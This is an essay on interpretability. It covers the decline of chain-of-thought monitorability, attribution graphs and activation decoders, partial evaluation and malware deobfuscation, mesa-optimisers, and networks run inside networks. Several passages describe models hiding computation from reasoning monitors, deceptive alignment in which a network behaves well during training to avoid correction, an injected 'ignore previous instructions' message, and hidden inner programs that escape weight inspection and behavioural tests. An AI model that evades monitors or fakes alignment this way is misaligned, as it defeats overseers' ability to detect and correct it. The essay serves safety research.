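The optimist's reply is weakest where a model writes nothing about what it is computing, and by late 2026 this case had become more common. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found that many properties that make models easy to oversee were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. One of these properties is that models need to write out their working to solve hard problems. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's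 GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without any written working. For the best earlier model in the tests, the figure was about 6 minutes. This matters in practice because developers typically have one model check another by reading its actions and its reasoning, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains.

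OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the trend to general progress. Models that predict text better after their initial training can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and some architecture changes have the same effect. Later stages of training can make models better at controlling what their reasoning contains. Earlier that year, OpenAI had found models surprisingly bad at this and taken it as good news. The newer study calls both abilities imperfect indicators, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

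The architecture may matter a great deal for the argument about programs, because a looped transformer can pass state from one round to the next without turning it into a token. A long calculation then doesn't have to go through the text. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) mentions a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, like the machine by Giannou and colleagues.

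Written reasoning can still be useful, but these limits mean researchers also need other ways to follow a computation, most obviously by examining the activations.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model gets from one prompt to one output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic describe the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They first train a substitute for the small networks inside a model's layers. It approximates those networks using a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at any moment.

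The researchers then run a single prompt and freeze each attention head's shares at the values from that run. With the shares fixed, one active feature affects another by multiplication, so the researchers can calculate every effect and draw it as an arrow. They add nodes for whatever the substitute gets wrong and remove features that hardly influence the output.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph for this prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". The word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

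In interpreter terms, "Texas" is part of the state, like the 10 on the stack halfway through program A. The arrows show steps the interpreter took on this prompt. The graph recovers little of the program here because the prompt already states the task.

Another experiment comes closer to separating a program from its data. Researchers prompted the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese. The graphs contained separate groups of features for the operation (finding an opposite), its operand ("small") and the language of the answer. The researchers could change each group without disturbing the others. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model gave a word similar to "small", and when they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", it gave the opposite of "hot". This is good evidence that the network had turned the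 sentence into something like an instruction with an operand. However, the program was very short, and the researchers could already read its text.

Frozen attention is a serious gap in the method, particularly for a network that works as an interpreter. In Percepta's machine, attention fetches the next instruction and finds the latest value on the stack. A graph with frozen attention could show that 3 and 5 contributed to 8, but not how the machine found those numbers or why it was adding them. Lindsey and colleagues also report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Understanding even a short prompt could take hours, and a long chain of thought has thousands of tokens, each with its own graph.

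### Decoders that put activations into words

A faster approach, which doesn't require building a graph, is to train a language model to describe activations. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained models to accept activations as part of their input and answer questions about them in English. A researcher can ask what the model that produced the activations is thinking about, or whether it is pursuing some goal.

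Some of the tests used models that held information missing from the text. For example, developers had trained one model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it, and the decoder had to name the word from the model's activations. On all four main tests, the best decoders did at least as well as earlier methods that use the network's internals. This result is more convincing because the decoders were not trained on activations from models with this kind of extra training.

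Such a decoder usually recovers the model's state at one moment, such as a topic, an intermediate result or an intention. It can also identify the task, much as a function vector does, but it does not show the steps that led to that state. For example, if a decoder outputs "the model is thinking of Texas", that does not show whether the model inferred Texas from Dallas, inferred it from another clue in the prompt, or guessed.

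A fluent answer may also reflect the decoder's reasoning instead of the model's. Because different prompts almost surely produce different activations, a powerful enough decoder could infer the prompt's contents, reason about them, and report a conclusion that the model never reached. Researchers can test for this by changing the activations in line with the decoder's description and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. They can also run the decoder on a network with random weights, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends for other methods.

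Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) builds a partial check into training. One model describes a vector in words, and another rebuilds the vector from the description alone. Leaving out something important makes the rebuilt vector less accurate, which discourages vague descriptions. But a description with a false detail may still lead to nearly the right vector, so the training does not guarantee that every statement in a description is true.

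### Meaning and mechanism

Some interpretability researchers think they have to study a network's activations to learn anything about its safety. Suppose part of a network is a classifier that computes 2x − y and chooses A if the result is positive and B otherwise. A and B could be cats and dogs if x and y measure properties of photographs, or harmful and harmless requests if x and y come from a request to a chatbot. The weights, 2 and −1, would be the same in both cases. To find out whether the classifier matters for safety, a researcher has to learn what A and B are, usually by seeing which inputs make x and y large.

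Kundu's Atari test is a practical example, because Claude relied largely on prior knowledge of what the bytes in the console's memory meant.

The argument is strongest for a part of a network on its own. A complete language model has a table that links each token to a vector, so its inputs and outputs have known meanings, and a researcher could in principle work inwards from them. Claude used the vocabulary this way when it picked out the model that always agreed with the user. But for features many layers from either end, tracing every connection from the weights would be far harder than running text through the model and looking at the activations.

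Researchers who study weights reply that activations show a model's thoughts but not the computation that produces them. On the stack machine, for example, a researcher who sees an unknown instruction turn 2 and 2 into 4 cannot tell whether it adds or multiplies. More runs would help, but the rule table gives the answer directly. Goodfire's method of splitting weights into simple pieces is one attempt to provide such a table for a trained network.

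Both sides have a point because they answer different questions. In the Dallas example, the activations are the practical way to discover that a feature stands for Texas, but only the weights can show that the model would follow the same steps if the prompt named Houston instead.

### The coverage problem

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish explaining why a model made one particular decision from explaining how it solves a general class of problems. They count a network's decision-making as understood when people can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals with the network. An attribution graph or a decoder's description explains one run and does not cover programs the system has not yet received.

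A log of Donkey Kong's start-up has the same gap, because it omits every rule that did not run. An engineer studying a single game could record more of its rules by playing longer. But an interpreter can run an unlimited number of new programs, so we would learn little about the next one even from a complete account of every program it has run so far.

Examining more runs helps, but it cannot rule out rare misbehaviour. If researchers examine 10,000 runs chosen at random from a model's ordinary use and find no misbehaviour, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 3 in 10,000, because at a higher rate they would probably have seen at least one case. A model that handles a billion requests a day could still give almost 300,000 bad answers daily at a rate below that limit.

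The estimate also holds only for requests like those in the sample. The GPT-4.1 models that Dubiński and colleagues trained on a mixture of insecure code and helpful conversations rarely gave misaligned answers to plain questions, but gave them far more often when a harmless-looking cue was present. Even a perfect explanation of a thousand runs without the cue would have given researchers little warning of this. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges the same difficulty for tests of behaviour. Developers can't test a model in every possible situation, so they rely on narrower tests and have to ask how well the results carry over to unfamiliar situations.

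One reply to the coverage problem is that a monitor could read each program as it arrives, together with the activations it causes, and stop the model if something looks wrong. Nobody would then need to read every program in advance, but the monitor would have to be fast and accurate. Attribution graphs are currently far too slow for this. Decoders are faster, and a monitor that misses some cases may still be worth having.

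But a developer cannot use a monitor to find out before release whether any prompt would get the model to help with a weapon, which is a question about all possible programs. For Loom, an engineer can answer a question of this kind from the weights, by proving a limit on the numbers that any program can store. Nobody can yet prove anything comparable about how a large language model will behave toward its users.

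## Combining the interpreter and its program into one explanation

To explain how a model handles a task in general, a researcher needs both the interpreter and the program, because the weights alone don't determine the program and a record of one run doesn't cover the others. Computer scientists have an exact method for combining the two, called partial evaluation. It specialises an interpreter to one program, producing a new program that does the same job without the interpreter.

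### Futamura's first projection

Let int(p, d) be the output when an interpreter runs program p on data d. A partial evaluator receives the interpreter and p, but not d, and produces a program t such that, for every d,

t(d) = int(p, d)

Yoshihiko Futamura proposed this in 1971, and it is now known as the first Futamura projection. In effect, t is a compiled version of p. *Retargeting an Abstract Interpreter for a New Language by Partial Evaluation* (2025) defines a partial evaluator generally as a program that takes any two-input program, plus a value for the first input, and returns a program that needs only the second. A partial evaluator is itself a two-input program, so it can also specialise a partial evaluator. Specialising one to an interpreter produces a compiler (the second projection), and specialising one to a partial evaluator produces a tool that turns interpreters into compilers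 (the third).

The stack machine described at the start is simple enough to specialise by hand for a program such as A, which doubles its input and adds one. At each step, everything except applying the rule depends only on the program, so a person can do it before the input arrives. The height of the stack at each line is also known in advance, so two ordinary variables can replace the stack, with a for the bottom position and b for the one above.

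| Line | Done in advance | Left until the input arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | fetch INPUT | a = input |
| 2 | fetch PUSH 2 | b = 2 |
| 3 | fetch MUL | a = a × b |
| 4 | fetch PUSH 1 | b = 1 |
| 5 | fetch ADD | a = a + b |
| 6 | fetch PRINT | print a |

Filling in the known values of b leaves a single line, "print 2 × input + 1", without the counter, stack, rule table or fetching. Program B becomes "print 2 × (input + 1)". Each line completely explains what the machine does with that program for every input, whereas an attribution graph describes a single run.

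The equation guarantees the right behaviour but not a useful explanation, because a copy of the interpreter with p stored beside it also satisfies it. Fallin and Bernstein (2025), in *Partial Evaluation, Whole-Program Compilation*, therefore set a stricter standard, which they call bytecode-erased compilation. Bytecode is a program in the form an interpreter reads. The compiled result must not contain the interpreter's loop or choose between rules as it runs, and every value from the program must appear in it as a constant.

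Even code that meets this standard can be hard to read. In *Obfuscation by Partial Evaluation of Distorted Interpreters*, Giacobazzi, Jones and Mastroeni distort an interpreter before specialising it. The resulting code behaves like the original program but is harder to understand, which helps protect software from inspection.

### A partial evaluator for real interpreters

Fallin and Bernstein's tool, weval, specialises existing interpreters written in languages such as C, with few changes to their code. The main obstacle is the interpreter's loop. Compilers routinely replace a variable with a constant if it has the same value whenever execution reaches a certain point. But every instruction of the interpreted program passes through the same loop, so the program counter, which tracks the current instruction, has many values there and the compiler treats it as unknown. This method therefore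 leaves the interpreter unchanged if the program has more than one instruction.

To solve this, the interpreter's developer adds an annotation that makes weval analyse the loop separately for each value of the counter. For each instruction, weval copies only the part of the loop that the instruction needs. If the program jumps back to an earlier instruction, weval connects the jump to the copy it has already made for that instruction, so a loop in the program becomes a loop in the result.

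Conditional jumps are harder because the next line depends on data that weval does not have. For these, weval lists the possible destinations and creates a branch for each. This fails for an instruction that can calculate an arbitrary destination, because there are too many possibilities to list.

The specialised code ran 2.17 times as fast on average as SpiderMonkey's ordinary JavaScript interpreter and 1.84 times as fast as the standard Lua interpreter. However, the original interpreter may have to remain for programs that create new code while they run.

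### Rewriting context as a change to the weights

Transformers already routinely use a simple kind of partial evaluation. If a prompt is fixed and only the text after it varies, software can store the prompt's keys and values and reuse them. But the model still attends to them for each new token, much like an interpreter with a copy of the program beside it. Eliminating the separate program would require moving the prompt's effect into the weights and then removing the prompt.

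Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that a weight change can reproduce the effect of a context exactly, at least for one token at a time. Let A(x) be the output of an attention layer for token x alone, and A(C, x) its output when context C is present. The next part of the network multiplies this vector by a weight matrix W. The smallest change to W that makes up for removing the context is

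ΔW = W(A(C, x) − A(x)) A(x)ᵀ ÷ ‖A(x)‖²

where ‖A(x)‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in A(x). Multiplying W + ΔW by A(x) gives exactly W A(C, x), so the rest of the network receives the same numbers as before. ΔW is a rank-one matrix, like the pieces in Goodfire's method. Real transformers also add each layer's input back to its output, which requires a second change, to a vector of constants.

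For example, let W have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and suppose the context changes the attention output for some token from (1, 1) to (3, 1). The difference is (2, 0), which W maps to (2, 6). Since ‖(1, 1)‖² is 2, ΔW has the rows (1, 1) and (3, 3), and the new matrix has the rows (2, 3) and (6, 7). The table shows the results of applying this new matrix to the same token and to two others.

| Token | Attention output without context | With context | Correct result | Result from the new matrix |
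|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (5, 13) | (5, 13) |
| Second | (1, −1) | (2, −1) | (0, 2) | (−1, −1) |
| Third | (2, 0) | (3, 0) | (3, 9) | (4, 12) |

The change is exact for the first token and wrong for the others, because the formula depends on x. A different matrix, with the rows (2.5, 2.5) and (7.5, 5.5), is correct for the first two tokens. But the third token's output without context is the sum of the first two, so any matrix that is correct for those two must give (5, 15) for the third instead of the correct (3, 9). Dherin and colleagues conclude that for transformers in general, no single fixed change can represent a context exactly.

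Their theorem therefore does not provide one specialised network per program. Partial evaluation produces t before the data arrive, but here each new token needs its own ΔW, and calculating it requires processing the context first to get A(C, x). Dherin and colleagues stress that the network never performs this calculation, which is only mathematically equivalent to what it does. The equivalence also holds for untrained networks, so it is not evidence that a network has learned to interpret anything.

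Some simplified networks do have a fixed specialisation. In the gradient descent calculation described earlier, the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6) reduce to w = 3, and the specialised network computes 3 × x for every x. This is possible because attention in these networks skips the step that turns scores into shares, so the examples add up to a quantity that does not depend on x.

Later papers extend the exact result, but the weight change still depends on the token. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) covers every position in the text, with a separate weight change for each. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, adapt the method to current designs such as Gemma and Llama. They asked Gemma 3 models for a Martian weather forecast by a slightly annoyed robot, then removed the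 prompt and changed the weights instead. The changed models gave nearly the same probabilities for each next token, but the researchers had to recalculate the weights for every token.

They also point out that infinitely many weight changes would produce the same output. In theory, changing only the last layer would be enough. So a researcher who examines one such change may learn as much about how someone chose to calculate it as about the program in the prompt.

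### One fixed change for each prompt

Other researchers accept some error to get a change they can reuse. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, run a model on examples with and without an instruction, then calculate the fixed change that best reproduces the instruction's effect across all the examples. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion weights.

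| Instruction | With the prompt | With changed weights and no prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply numbers | 100 | 100 |
| Translate Spanish words into English | 98.4 | 95.0 |
| Name a country's capital | 79.0 | 47.6 |
| Look up a word in an invented dictionary of 32 entries | 100 | 91 |

The change worked perfectly for arithmetic and much less well for capitals. For the invented dictionaries, accuracy also dropped sharply when the questions used a different format from the examples. The equation for partial evaluation must hold for every d, but this method makes it hold approximately for data like the examples.

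A faster approach is to train a hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another network. In *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026), a frozen language model reads a document, and a hypernetwork turns the activations from each layer into a small change to the next layer's weights. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) uses a similar design, and the model can then answer questions without the document in its prompt. *Internalizer* (2026) shares most of its hypernetwork between different language models. *LatentSkill* (2026) applies this approach to written agent skills, which are closer to programs than documents are.

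These hypernetworks need only one forward pass per context, but they predict a suitable weight change instead of deriving it. The form of the change also depends on the method. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) found in *Latent Merger* that hypernetworks make similar changes for different documents, while ordinary fine-tuning makes nearly unrelated ones. A researcher who learned to read one kind of change might be unable to read the other.

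*Program-as-Weights*, a system by Zhang and colleagues, stores programs as additional weights. On a test of loosely defined text tasks, its small interpreter answered correctly 9.8 per cent of the time with an ordinary prompt and 73.8 per cent with a compiled program. A model more than 50 times larger scored 68.7 per cent with ordinary prompts, although the two did about equally well on tasks that users had submitted. The interpreter still receives a restatement of the task in words, so the program is not stored entirely in the weights.

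The compiled programs are no easier to understand. The task descriptions in the test average 0.73 kilobytes of English, while each compiled program is about 23 megabytes, roughly 30,000 times as large, and consists of millions of numbers that nobody can read. Specialising the stack machine, by contrast, produced a short formula because a person worked through known rules and simplified the result.

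### Malware on a custom virtual machine

Security analysts often have to recover a program that runs on an unfamiliar interpreter. Some malware authors use commercial tools such as VMProtect to translate parts of their code into instructions for a virtual machine, a processor that exists only in software. The tool partly randomizes the instruction set, so the same byte might mean addition in one file and multiplication in another. It then packages the translated program with an interpreter and destroys the original code.

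The argument's third premise is common knowledge in this field. Yadegari, Johannesmeyer and colleagues observe in *A Generic Approach to Automatic Deobfuscation of Executable Code* that the interpreter's code reveals very little about the original program's logic. Analysts have developed two main ways around this problem.

The first is to decode the virtual machine. *Unpacking Virtualization Obfuscators* (Rolles, 2009) describes a method in which an analyst first works out what each of the machine's instructions does. The analyst has to do this only once per protection tool, because the instruction sets a tool generates are similar. Software can then identify the variant in a particular file, translate the hidden program into simpler steps and remove the unnecessary ones.

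That last stage is very similar to specialising the stack machine. VMProtect's machine also uses a stack, so nearly every line of the translated program puts a number on the stack or takes one off. Rolles replaces pairs of these operations with direct assignments and fills in the known constants. In one example, this reduces 16 lines to a single subtraction.

Rolles prints a recovered passage beside the original code, and the two are almost identical. In one place, the recovered code subtracts 84 from a register where the original subtracts 88, probably because the simplification ignored a change of 4 that an earlier instruction had made. Small mistakes about how the interpreter works can therefore end up in the explanation of the program.

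Sharif, Lanzi and colleagues (2009), in *Automatic reverse engineering of malware emulators*, automated much of the decoding. Their system runs the malware in a protected environment, records every processor instruction, and follows the flow of data to find where the hidden program is stored and what its instructions mean. In tests on malware protected by VMProtect and a similar tool, it recovered the instruction sets accurately. So analysts can use recordings to learn about both the interpreter and the program.

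The second way is to leave the virtual machine undecoded. *Deobfuscation of Virtualization-Obfuscated Software* (Coogan, Lu and Debray, 2011) starts from system calls, which are requests a program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file. Malware can do little harm without them. The method works backwards through a recording of the program's run to find the instructions that affected each system call, and discards the rest because they probably belong to the interpreter.

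Standard tools for tracing causes backwards fail here because they also include any instruction that determined whether a later one would run. The interpreter's loop determines whether every later instruction runs, so almost the whole interpreter stays in the trace. Coogan and colleagues avoid this by following only the values at first and identifying the program's own conditional jumps separately.

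| | Decoding the virtual machine | Working from recorded behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| What analysts need to know first | how the interpreter fetches and executes instructions | how programs affect the outside world |
| What they recover | the program's instructions, potentially including ones that never ran | a simplified version of what the program did in the recorded runs |
| When it fails | the interpreter has an unexpected design | important code did not run |

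Coogan and colleagues consider their method less accurate than decoding but applicable to more kinds of protection, including several stacked interpreters. Yadegari and colleagues miss less code by calculating inputs that should send the program down other paths, then recording those runs too.

Neither approach has solved the problem. *Static Detection of Core Structures in Tigress Virtualization-Based Obfuscation* (2026) reports that most work still relies on running the code, which misses some paths and produces very large recordings. The tool in *A Core-Structure-Based Automated Analysis Tool for Commercial Virtualization Obfuscation Deobfuscation* (2026) recovered exact equivalents of small programs, but it does not yet analyze conditional jumps.

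### From virtual machines to networks

An analyst who wants the whole program has to understand the interpreter, because the hidden bytes have no meaning without it. An analyst who only needs to know what happened in certain runs can skip that step. The same choice applies to language models. Attribution graphs resemble Coogan and colleagues' method, since they also trace one output backwards and drop whatever had little influence on it. A researcher who wants to predict what a model will do with a prompt on untried inputs would need something closer to decoding.

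Analysts who skip the virtual machine still rely on the real processor, a lower-level interpreter they understand completely. The network's architecture plays the same role for researchers, who know exactly how it multiplies and adds. But a list of multiplications is much further from a readable explanation than a list of processor instructions is.

Decoding also depends on clear boundaries between instructions. weval needs a counter, and Rolles's method needs a separate piece of interpreter code for each instruction. Percepta's constructed network has counterparts to both, but training does not guarantee either. A trained transformer may carry out parts of several operations in the same layer or spread one operation over many layers, with no definite point where it fetches the next instruction.

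A network also does not keep its program separate from its data. A researcher can treat a company's system prompt as p and a customer's message as d, and the equation for partial evaluation still makes sense. But the customer's message may contain instructions too, and the model may follow them. Specialising the model to the prompt "follow the user's instructions" would leave almost the entire interpreter in place, as can happen when an interpreter is specialised to a program that creates new code while it runs.

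A narrower prompt, such as one for sorting messages into urgent and not urgent, might reduce to something much simpler. The result would still need the knowledge in the weights that the task uses, such as what makes a message urgent. If the model sometimes follows an instruction in a message to ignore its previous instructions, an exact specialisation must do the same, so it would also need to keep the machinery for carrying out whatever instructions a message contains.

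## Optimisers running as programs inside a network

A model that follows instructions in its context could run a program that pursues a goal. This matters for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, because a system's goals are among the things safety researchers most hope to find inside it. If the weights hold only an interpreter and the goal is in the program, researchers who search the weights will miss the goal.

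### What a mesa-optimiser is

The usual term for a network with goals of this kind comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through options, such as plans or outputs, for those that score well on an objective that the system itself explicitly represents. Training is an optimiser in this sense, because it searches through possible weights for ones that do well on the training objective. If the resulting network also searches, it is a mesa-optimiser, and its own objective is the mesa-objective. ("Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta".)

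The definition concerns what happens inside a system, not its results. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but its inventor did the search for a good design. Similarly, training optimises an image classifier, but the classifier itself does not usually optimise anything.

Programmers choose the training objective but not the mesa-objective, which can be anything that led to good results in training. Hubinger gave an example on the podcast AXRP in 2021. Suppose training rewards a network for reaching the end of small mazes, and a green arrow always marks the end. Researchers then put the network in larger mazes, with the arrow somewhere in the middle. The network might get lost, go to the end, or go skilfully to the arrow. The researchers could not have predicted from its behaviour in training whether it would go to the end or the arrow, because the two were always in the same place.

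Hubinger's more worrying case is deceptive alignment, in which the network's objective is to reach the arrow, but it can predict that training would correct that objective. Its best plan is to go to the end of every maze until training is over. This plan would produce good behaviour during training, so such behaviour is no evidence against deceptive alignment.

Researchers who want to know the objective therefore have to look inside the network. The question is where.

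### Three places for an objective

Suppose a network plans deliveries and has to choose one of three routes.

| Route | Distance | Toll |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 km | £6 |
| B | 12 km | £3 |
| C | 15 km | none |

The network scores each route and picks the best. It picks A if it scores routes by distance and C if it scores them by toll. The search is the same in both cases, and only the scoring rule differs. That rule could be in the weights, the activations or text.

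If training rewarded only short trips, the weights may multiply a trip's distance by −1 and its toll by 0, in which case a researcher could find the objective by finding those two numbers.

Alternatively, the network may begin each job without a preference and learn what the customer wants from the payments it receives. After a few deliveries, its hidden state holds the two numbers, which differ between customers. The networks that Duan and colleagues trained to play bandit games learn in much the same way, and Hubinger and colleagues cite that work as evidence that recurrent networks can learn optimisation algorithms.

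Or a language model may read a note that says "take the cheapest route" and compare the three tolls in its written reasoning. The note could come from the customer, or the model could have written it during an earlier job.

| Where the scoring rule is | What the weights show |
|---|---|
| Weights | the network prefers short routes |
| Activations | the network scores routes and adjusts the scoring to fit its payments |
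| Text | the model can compare routes and tends to follow notes |

A search of the weights for an objective could succeed only in the first row. In the other two, it might still find the machinery that compares options and the place where that machinery gets its scoring rule. That would show that the network is an optimiser that can optimise for many objectives, but not which one it is optimising for now.

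An objective in the activations can also depend on one in the weights. The network that learns from its payments has a fixed tendency to seek payment, and it prefers low tolls only because that is how it gets paid by this customer. A researcher who found only the fixed tendency could predict that the network would seek payment, but not which road it would choose.

The 2019 definition of a mesa-optimiser best fits a network whose objective is in its weights. Hubinger and colleagues stress that the term refers to a whole network that implements some optimisation process, rather than a smaller agent inside it. A model that follows a search procedure in its context is more like a 6502 processor running a chess program, where the chip searches for good moves only when it runs the program. So training could produce only an interpreter, and the running system could still become an optimiser when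 its context contains the right text.

### Programs that run other programs

Suppose researchers understand the interpreter in the weights and have found the program in the context. That program may itself be an interpreter, running another program held somewhere in the state. By the argument's third premise, explaining one level then leaves the next unexplained.

There is also no general way to tell which level is the last. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether it can act as a universal interpreter, because that is a property of what the program computes. A real system has finite memory, so the chain must end somewhere, but a researcher may not know where.

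In *Towards formalizing universality*, Paul Christiano (2019) approaches this problem from the side of the overseer, meaning the person, team or AI system that checks another computation. He asks whether the overseer could know everything the computation knows, rather than whether it could explain every step. He calls an overseer "ascription universal" if it is better informed than any computation up to some level of complexity.

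To make this precise, he needs a way to say what each side believes. This is easy for the overseer, since we can ask it questions and take its answers at face value. The other computation may not answer questions, or may not answer honestly, so we may ascribe beliefs to it in any reasonable way. For example, we can assume that a chess program is trying to win and infer from its moves which positions it rates highly. We can do the same for any part of a computation.

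Christiano then compares the two sets of beliefs from the point of view of a judge, who in practice is whoever has to decide whether to trust the overseer. The overseer dominates the computation if, for every quantity X,

judge's estimate of X = overseer's estimate of X

even after the judge has learned what both of them believe. (The full definition also covers a judge who has only partial information about those beliefs.) Suppose a computation proposes a design for a computer. The overseer puts the chance of a hidden backdoor at 2 per cent, while the computation's behaviour implies 90 per cent. If the overseer dominates, the judge should still believe 2 per cent. That is sensible only if the overseer has already taken account of whatever lay behind the 90.

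No fixed overseer could dominate every computation, because some computations are always too large for it. Christiano therefore lets the overseer grow with the computation it checks. In the practical version, the overseer may also use that computation as a hint, for instance by sharing a network's weights and activations throughout training.

One of Christiano's examples closely resembles the problem of interpreters. A program simulates a room atom by atom, and the room contains two people, Alice and Bob. Arguably this computation includes whatever Alice and Bob believe. But an overseer that knows the laws of physics and every atom's position still has to work out which patterns of atoms amount to one of Alice's beliefs. The laws of physics are like the interpreter, and Alice is like a program several levels up. Christiano hopes the overseer could search for a translation between atoms and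 beliefs by checking which one best explains other facts about the room.

Christiano also considered a process f that designs a new reasoner g. If f has good reasons to expect g to work, an overseer that knows everything f knows will have those reasons too. Those reasons make g easier to oversee, and the overseer can repeat the process with any reasoner that g designs. Christiano was tentatively optimistic about such chains. He worried more about computations that a search had selected because they worked, without any argument for why they work that the overseer could recover.

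This gives overseers a standard to meet but no method for meeting it. Christiano did not define which ways of ascribing beliefs are reasonable, and he thought none of the practical schemes in his post would be good enough without further ideas. The step from f to g also offers little help with interpreters, because it relies on the overseer learning a designer's reasons for its design, and the 6502 has no reasons for running Donkey Kong.

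### A language model inside a language model

Two projects from 2026 show that a network really can run another network as a program.

Both build on *Qwenputer* (Agrawal, 2026), which added a complete processor to Qwen3.5-4B, an open language model. The processor follows RISC-V, a standard instruction set that many real chips use, and occupies 11 new layers in front of Qwen's original 32. A compiler calculated every weight in the new layers, and Qwen's original weights did not change.

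The processor's memory depends on an unusual feature of the Qwen design. Three in four of its attention layers carry a fixed-size table from one token to the next instead of storing keys and values for each token. At each token, the layer multiplies the whole table by a number called the gate, then moves one row part of the way towards a new value. The write strength determines how far the row moves. Suppose the table has three rows holding 7, 4 and 9, and the layer writes 5 to the middle row.

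| Gate | Write strength | Table afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 6.3, 4.3, 8.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 7, 5, 9 |

When both numbers are 1, nothing fades and the new value replaces the old one exactly, so the table works like ordinary computer memory.

The processor runs as the model generates tokens. For a typical instruction, the first token specifies the row to change, the second the value, and the third ends the instruction. The processor passes the official RISC-V tests, and Agrawal ran 18 million instructions on it without an error. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI model gets a 32-bit RISC-V CPU compiled directly into its weights*, it can run the game Doom, though very slowly.

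It also runs MicroPython, which is itself an interpreter. When a user gives it a Python program, the weights implement a processor, the processor runs MicroPython, and MicroPython runs the user's program. So the recursive case exists, at least in a deliberately built machine.

Agrawal's second system, QwenPU, adds a unit that does arithmetic on many numbers at once. Its processor can run stories260K, a language model with 260,000 weights that writes children's stories. Chawla and Dhiman (2026) describe QwenPU in *LM²* and compare it with their own system. The outer model, or host, generates about 53,000 tokens for each token the inner model produces. An inner token is 2.11 characters long on average, so each character of the story takes about 25,000 host tokens.

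LM² does without the processor. Chawla and Dhiman compiled an inner model directly into added layers, so that one forward pass of the host produces one character. The difficulty was accuracy, because the host's number format can't represent every whole number above 256. They therefore trained a new inner model with small whole-number weights and simple on-off neurons. Each neuron adds up its inputs to get a sum z, then outputs 1 if z reaches a threshold θ and 0 if it does not. Two ordinary units in the host can compute this exactly:

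output = relu(z − θ + 1) − relu(z − θ)

Relu leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If θ is 3, a sum of 2 gives 0 − 0 = 0, a sum of 3 gives 1 − 0 = 1, and a sum of 5 gives 3 − 2 = 1.

| | QwenPU | LM² |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-0.8B |
| What the added layers implement | a processor | the inner model itself |
| Weights in the inner model | 260,000 | 5.7 million |
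| Host tokens per character | about 25,000 | 1 |
| Inner-model operations per host token | about 6 | about 1.26 million |
| Bits per character on unseen stories | 0.894 | 1.145 |

Fewer bits per character mean better predictions. A score of 0.894 corresponds to a typical probability of 54 per cent for the correct next character, and 1.145 to 45 per cent. LM² uses far fewer tokens but predicts stories less well, even though its inner model is much larger. Chawla and Dhiman suspect that the restrictions that made direct compilation possible caused the weaker predictions, but they did not test each restriction separately. The systems also run different inner models on different hosts, so the table does not show the overhead of interpretation for any single network.

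LM²'s inner model is in its layers, so a researcher who read all the weights would find it. QwenPU's added layers instead implement a processor that can run any network that fits in its memory, so reading all of QwenPU's weights would not even reveal that the program is a language model.

Tests of ordinary behaviour might miss the inner model in either case. When Chawla and Dhiman gave LM² and the original Qwen the same 16 prompts, 15 of the continuations were identical. File size is a much better clue, because LM² takes up 18.1 gigabytes, whereas 0.8 billion weights at 16 bits each take up 1.6.

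Neither system contains a mesa-optimiser, because people designed both and the inner models continue stories without searching for ways to achieve a goal. The systems show that one network can run inside another, but not whether training would ever produce such an arrangement.

### What nesting costs

The number of host tokens QwenPU needs to generate its stories seems to rule out another level of nesting. If the inner model ran another model with the same overhead, each character would take 25,000 × 25,000 = 625 million host tokens. Even at the 30,000 tokens per second that Tzamos reports for Percepta's much smaller network, that is nearly six hours per character.

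But QwenPU needs so much computation mostly because a language model does so much arithmetic, and other programs can be much smaller. Qwenputer and Percepta's network both show that an efficient interpreter needs only a few tokens per instruction. A program that compares 1,000 plans and uses 20 instructions on each would run 20,000 instructions.

| How the program runs | Host tokens at three per instruction |
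|---|---|
| Directly on the processor | 60,000 |
| On an interpreter that spends 50 instructions on each of the program's | 3 million |
| On a second such interpreter that runs on the first | 150 million |

One level of interpretation is practical, then, and a second might be, but the overhead multiplies quickly after that. Where users pay for tokens or training penalises waste, a deep stack of interpreters would be at a serious disadvantage, and its token use would be hard to overlook.

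An inner program may not need its own planning machinery. The instruction "Take the cheapest route" can be only four words because the model that reads it can already compare prices. A harmful objective can be just as short. The most plausible optimiser outside the weights is therefore a sentence or two of text that directs a capable model's existing skills towards some goal, rather than a network hidden inside a simulated processor.

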